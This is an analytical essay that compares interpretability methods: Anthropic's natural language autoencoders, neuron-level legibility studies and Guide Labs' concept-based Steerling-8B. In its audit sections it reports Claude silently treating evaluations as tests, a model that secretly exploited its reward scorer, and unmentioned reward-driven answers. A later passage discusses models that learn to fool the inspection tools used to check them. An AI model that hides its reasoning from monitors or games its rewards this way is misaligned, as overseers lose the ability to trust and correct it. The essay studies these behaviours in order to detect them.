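Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a practical reply to the charge that post hoc tools do not help with real models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. The first receives the internal activity at one token and writes a short text about it. The second tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. Both copies are trained to reduce the reconstruction error, so the text must carry information about the activity.

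The method is post hoc because nobody trained the original model to support it. The method's own training does not explicitly reward explanations for being true or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training the pair on summaries written by another Claude model. After that step, the reconstructions accounted for about 30–40% of the variation in the activity, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

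Adebayo's worry is justified here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The first copy is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the activity does not contain. The researchers advise reading the explanations for themes and verifying the rest, but Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which suggests that the explanations are more reliable than that.

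Even so, the tool was useful when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian after the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and found such examples when they searched the data.

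This partly answers Adebayo's 2022 study, in which explanations did little to help users who did not already suspect the fault. The auditors knew the symptom but not the cause, and they used the explanations to decide where to look. Once they found the faulty data, it no longer mattered whether the explanations were faithful.

In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer. A second method gave the same result, but it traced the effects of sparse autoencoder features, so it depends on one of the tools that Guide Labs criticises. The search of the training data was a more independent check.

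The researchers also looked for signs that Claude represented a situation as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the explanation of any token referred to a test. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 counted, and both were conversations about designing tests. More than 5% of transcripts counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which Claude had never mentioned being tested. Nobody can observe the correct answer, so they checked whether the rate changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the model's internal activity towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed it away. It also fell or stayed level when they made prompts more realistic, although several of those differences were within the noise.

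One experiment also tested whether an explanation could predict the effect of an intervention. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted both versions back into internal activity and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activity. This is evidence that the explanation can predict the direction of the effect, though not evidence that it can predict the size. The researchers say the underlying behaviour is brittle and apparently does not replicate on Anthropic's public service. The experiment also supports Guide Labs' complaint about written reasons, because the system prompt changed the model's answer but the model never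 mentioned the reward.

### Are ordinary networks already legible?

Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, disputes the premise that ordinary training leaves no readable structure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that turned them away from single neurons. A famous example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron when they run out of neurons. Cammarata thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

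He thinks most apparent mixtures in language models have a similar history. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then extended to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job.

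If Cammarata is right, Adebayo goes too far in flatly calling tidy internal organisation a false hope. But Cammarata's work on image classifiers also gives Adebayo some support. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original classifier were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same data and model size. So the way developers build a network does affect how easy it is to interpret, as Adebayo says, though these developers weren't trying to make theirs easier to interpret.

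A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), offers firmer evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents describe each neuron they studied. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and it was 95% accurate when the comparison was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, since random text is rarely on the neuron's topic.

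In a harder test that went beyond labels, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activity that a model had simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is much like Guide Labs' condition of agreement, since it checks whether an explanation can replace the part it describes. The explanations passed it only where the neuron is most active, and with a sizeable error.

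Other researchers have found both support and problems:

- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name John both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel.
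- inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models to see how many neurons each needs to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold. Someone tracing a single prediction would have more to read in the larger model.
- testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, holds the findings up against one of the field's original aims, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not cover an unusual situation.

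Outside experts were sceptical of the essay before the companion study appeared. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. This could be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little about how they combine to produce a plan or a lie.

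The neuron studies weaken Adebayo's claim about what training usually produces, but not his point about guarantees. If 2% of a million neuron poles remain unexplained, something important could be happening in any of those 20,000.

### Finding leads and certifying safety

How much the criticism matters depends on what a tool is for. An auditor looking for leads can tolerate many false alarms, because other tests will decide which leads are real. Oh (2024) defends post hoc methods on similar philosophical grounds, arguing that outside validation can justify using an imperfect explanation. In the case of the Russian replies, for example, the explanations were unreliable in detail, but the training data settled the question.

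This defence is weaker when nobody can check the claim from outside. For example, we have no record to compare with the claim that Claude represents a conversation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only show that their measure moves in the right direction, and they warn against reading a rate of 20% as a 20% belief.

Certifying that a model has no serious fault is much harder, because a fault that the tool misses leaves no lead to follow up. Natural language autoencoders do miss things. On an evaluation that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude's own words revealed awareness of a test more often than the autoencoders' explanations did. This is partly because the explanations covered only 50 tokens sampled from a very long response, but even explanations for tokens next to an explicit statement of that awareness omitted it.

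Auditors can also miss a fault because of the layer they examine. Anthropic's researchers gave auditing agents a model that had secretly learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find this root cause without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when the researchers trained a natural language autoencoder on a later layer of the same model, its explanations mentioned individual biases and not the scoring system that connected them, so an auditor who looked only there could have missed the root cause.

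Adebayo's criticism is therefore much stronger against using interpretability to certify models than against using it to find leads to investigate. Neither of his company's two main statements of the case covers the newest evidence. He last revised his essay in March 2026, before Anthropic's May paper. Madsen and colleagues wrote in August but do not cite that paper, and Goodfire's studies came later. All three companies have an interest in the outcome, since Guide Labs sells the alternative to post hoc tools, Goodfire sells interpretability products, and Anthropic was using its own method to audit its own model. Anthropic has at least released training code and versions of the tool for open models, so outsiders can measure how often the tool misses faults they plant themselves.

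## Steerling-8B: how it works, what it costs and how well it can be corrected

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, is a test of Adebayo's proposal to build interpretable models. Guide Labs trained it from scratch with named concepts built in. The company released a base version, which continues a given text, in February 2026. Its August paper also covers a version tuned to follow instructions.

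### Labelling the training text

A model can learn to use named concepts only if someone first marks where they occur, and no suitable list of concepts existed. To make one, Madsen and colleagues cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each passage with words and phrases. They then grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels, almost all of which describe content, from broad themes to very narrow topics. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment. A smaller model then applied the labels to the whole training corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

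To test whether people recognise these concepts, the researchers sampled 100 of them and showed nine people only the words most strongly associated with each. The participants judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and noise in 17%. Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar but different concepts. The names therefore suit the word lists, at least where the lists make sense. But the lists came from the labelled text and the study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it cannot show that a variable inside the model encodes the concept it is named after.

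### From hidden state to logit

The model predicts a token in five steps:

1. The main network reads the text and produces a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small extra network gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1. Every concept has its own learned direction, and the model adds up the directions of the 32 highest-scoring concepts, weighted by their scores, to get $\hat{k}$.
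3. Another small network does the same with up to 128 of 101,196 unnamed concepts, which have no labels and take shape during training. Their sum is $\hat{u}$.
4. The residual is whatever remains: $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$.
5. The output layer multiplies each part by the weights $W_y$ for a candidate token $y$ and adds up the results.

Because the output layer is linear, the logit is the sum of three terms:

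$$\ell_y = \underbrace{W_y \cdot \hat{k}}_{\text{named}} + \underbrace{W_y \cdot \hat{u}}_{\text{unnamed}} + \underbrace{W_y \cdot \varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Suppose the named concepts contribute 2.0 to a token's logit, the unnamed concepts 1.5 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 4.0. Madsen and colleagues define "concept contribution" as the share that comes from the named and unnamed concepts together. Here that share is 3.5 / 4.0 = 0.875, although the named concepts supply only half of the logit.

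The sum is exact for any set of concepts, because the residual is by definition whatever remains. Even if all the concept directions were random, the residual would change to fit and the three terms would still add up to 4.0. The decomposition is therefore useful only to the extent that the residual is small and the labels are true. An edit has exactly the predicted effect only if the residual keeps its old value. If the model recalculated the residual after the edit, the new residual would cancel the change.

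On held-out text, the measured concept contribution is 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction tuning. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts. Madsen and colleagues don't report the share for named concepts alone, which is what a user would most want to know. Users have to interpret unnamed concepts after training, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder. The metric also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the named concepts contribute 5.0, the unnamed ones −4.5 and the residual 0.5, the logit is 1.0 and the residual supplies half of it, but the measured concept contribution is 0.95.

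Steerling-8B's output can also be explained in terms of input words. It is a diffusion model that writes by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Because it was trained with masks, a mask can stand in for a missing word, which answers Guide Labs' objection to deleting words from ordinary models. But Madsen and colleagues score the input words with integrated gradients, which runs the model on blends of the mask and the word. They describe these blends as states that the model was trained on, but training used only the mask or the word, never a blend. Masking the word completely would fit their argument better.

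### Whether the labels are true

Concept leakage occurs when a variable encodes more than its label describes, such as a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. Training encourages leakage because it rewards the model for predicting words, and extra information in a named concept can improve those predictions.

As a countermeasure, the developers often gave the output layer the correct labels during pretraining in place of the model's own concept scores. To test this on a smaller model, they had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well each concept's label matched the words the concept most promotes, with 4 meaning mostly on topic with minor noise. The ratings averaged about 3.7 when the developers used the correct labels at least half the time, but only 2.6 when they phased them out. They did phase out the correct labels later in Steerling-8B's training, because a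 model in use doesn't have them. Steerling-8B still scored 3.77 afterwards, and 3.81 after instruction tuning.

This test would catch a "sports" variable that promoted cooking words, but not one that promoted sports words and also carried information about gender. A more direct test would be to change the gender of the people in sports passages and check whether the variable's value changes too.

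A short post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, accuses Guide Labs of using "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the readings of the tool people use to inspect it. The model may then learn to produce good readings while something else drives its behaviour. The post suggests that the concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions, but invites correction.

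Taken literally, this is wrong, because the named concepts are terms in the logit. But the decisive information could still be in the unnamed concepts or the residual, or have leaked into a named concept, and the labels would then be misleading. Guide Labs' current training is a mild case of the technique. It rewards the model for recognising what a passage is about and does not penalise it for having a suspicious concept active, so training puts no particular pressure on the model to hide one. Madsen and colleagues suggest a riskier step for the future, which is to reward models according to which concepts they use to decide. A developer who penalised a "deception" concept in this way might get a model that deceives without activating it.

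### What the concepts cost

The concept layer adds about 4% to Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the layer would add less than 1% to a frontier model's parameters, but this assumes the same number of concepts, and they hope to extend the list to millions.

The best evidence about how the concept layer affects capability comes from matched runs. The researchers trained models with and without the layer, using the same data and main network, and compared how fast prediction error fell as compute increased. For both diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors, error fell at least as fast with the layer as without it, so nothing suggests that the loss in capability grows with scale. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had already described this loss as a "fixed tax" based on smaller comparisons.

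But the scaling estimates are imprecise. For diffusion models, the 90% interval for the error that would remain with unlimited scale runs from 1.95 to 2.84 without concepts and from 0.14 to 2.47 with them. The central estimates favour the models with concepts, probably because the concept layer makes up most of the smallest models. These smallest models therefore perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement with scale look steep.

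The target budgets for the models with concepts differ only by a factor of about 31, although the paper describes the runs as covering three orders of magnitude of compute. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of those models. The fitted curve predicted Steerling-8B's error fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72), which is a reason to trust it for models with concepts. But that prediction doesn't measure the penalty at Steerling-8B's size, because the matched pairs stop at 5 billion parameters, and any claim about frontier models requires extrapolating much further.

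Madsen and colleagues also report that the concepts themselves improve with scale, but one of their four measures, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, shows how much this depends on the method. Lower overlap is better. One fitted curve predicted an overlap of 2.16 for Steerling-8B and another predicted 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, and it rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

The residual helps explain why adding the concepts reduces performance so little. With it, the three parts add up to the original hidden state, so the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without any concepts. The developers randomly hid the residual during training to push information into the concepts, but did not remove it. Ismail and colleagues had described a stricter design that sent only the concepts to the output layer, and reported almost the same accuracy with and without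 concepts. But when Madsen and colleagues left the residual out of a small model, capability dropped sharply. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, was about 31% instead of 36%. They kept the residual because they didn't know how the loss would compound in larger models.

The February announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), nonetheless states that dropping the residual has "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. That experiment removed the residual from a finished model whose training had included running without it, whereas the later experiment trained a model without a residual from the start. The small penalty in the August scaling runs therefore applies to models that can bypass their concepts, and a strict bottleneck might carry a much larger one.

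Comparisons with other developers' models instead measure how well the finished model performs. Each column below averages a different set of benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
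| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B scores about 11% below their average as a base model and about 26% below after instruction tuning. This gap can't be attributed to interpretability alone, because the models also differ in data, compute and design. The developers also made at least one unrelated mistake. Late in pretraining, they masked too much of the text, and the model lost about a quarter of its peak score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before further training repaired the damage. Still, the table shows that a model with built-in concepts can match some ordinary models of its size, though all of these are far weaker than today's leading models.

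### Steering had to be trained too

Steering should be easy in a model that already has a direction for every concept. To amplify a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its direction to the hidden state at several layers of the main network. To suppress it, they subtract the direction and lower the logits of the words it promotes. These edits change the main network's later computation, so the exact sum at the output does not predict their full effect.

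The steering test covered 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each generated text two scores, each from 0 to 2, for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
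| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Roughly a third of concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered, which they associate with rarer concepts. They concluded that the model had never encountered such edits in pretraining. By Guide Labs' standard, these interventions were therefore not yet valid, even though the concept directions were built into the model.

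The researchers therefore trained the model to respond to steering, using text with concept labels on each token. In a matched comparison, this raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 with little change in capability. The final base model scored 1.15, about the same as the earlier model with a prompt. The gain from training supports Adebayo's view that developers should train for the interventions they want to use, but the final score gives little reason to prefer steering to simply prompting the model.

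Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that, on a sample of harmful requests, the share that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. The company used two methods: suppressing the concepts active in a harmful answer, and imposing the concept pattern of the reply "I cannot help with that". The company says this worked better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

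The post does not state how many requests the company tested or how the refusal pattern affected harmless ones. The pattern could make the model refuse those too, so someone would have to decide when to apply it. A forced refusal also shows only that the pattern can control the output, not which concept caused the harmful answer.

### An outside test on medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could correct mistakes. The researchers asked Steerling-8B to spot hazards, such as drug interactions, in patient messages. Of 132 hazardous cases written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts that best separated caught hazards from missed ones in the other cases, then overwrote those concepts' scores.

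| Change | Missed hazards fixed (of 85) | Correct detections broken (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high but normal value | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Changing the hazard concepts was no better than changing random ones (p = 0.84). The last row suggests that many of the changes in verdicts are noise. More than 99.9% of concept scores were already below 0.01, so setting 20 random ones to zero should hardly affect the model, yet 55 of the 132 verdicts changed. The baseline answers involved random sampling, and the paper specifies deterministic answers only for some of its tests on another model. If Steerling-8B flagged hazards at random at its overall detection rate of 36%, a rerun without any edit would fix about 30 missed hazards and lose about 30 correct detections. The study is therefore weak evidence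 that steering does damage, but it also found no benefit distinguishable from chance.

Basu and colleagues suggest that the named concepts contribute too little to matter, since nearly all their scores are close to zero. But the model is designed to use at most 32 of the 33,732 concepts at a time, so nearly all the scores would be close to zero even if the concepts in use mattered. Basu and colleagues also suggest that the relevant information may bypass the concepts, which is harder to dismiss while nobody outside the company knows how much of each logit the named concepts supply.

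The study has other limits. It covers one task, and the researchers detected warnings by searching for set phrases. A more lenient set of phrases raised the number of hazards caught across all 400 cases, including real patient messages, from 51 to 62 of 144. The researchers cite the February release, so they probably tested the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They also overwrote concept scores directly, whereas Guide Labs had trained the model to respond to directions added in earlier layers. They describe the concept library as medical, but it is a general library, and about 8% of its concepts are medical. Most of its labels name topics, so it may have no concept for a judgement such as "this patient needs help today".

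The best result in the study came from a post hoc method on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers computed the average difference in internal activity between caught and missed hazards and added it while the model wrote its answer. This fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards and broke 4 of 65 correct detections. However, they tested the method on the same cases they used to compute the difference, which probably makes it look more effective than it is.

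### Similar training text is not a cause

In February, Guide Labs announced that Steerling-8B could trace any token to its training data, and a month later the company wrote of behaviour "traced to specific training influences". In their August paper, Madsen and colleagues claim much less. They retrieve training passages that resemble the output, and explicitly do not claim that these passages influenced it. To establish influence, they would have to estimate what the model would have written if it had trained without those passages.

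The paper's definition of similarity calls for comparing passages as Steerling-8B itself represents them. In the working system, a different model encoded the 11 billion training passages, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's internal state into that model's format. Two passages can therefore be close together in the search index even if Steerling-8B represents them quite differently.

The search can return training text that is only loosely related to the model's output. In one of the company's examples, Steerling-8B began a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and the search returned a page about disproof by counterexample. The model could have learned the proof elsewhere. Such matches can help a developer find harmful or copied text in a training set, but deleting that text and retraining might not change the model's behaviour.
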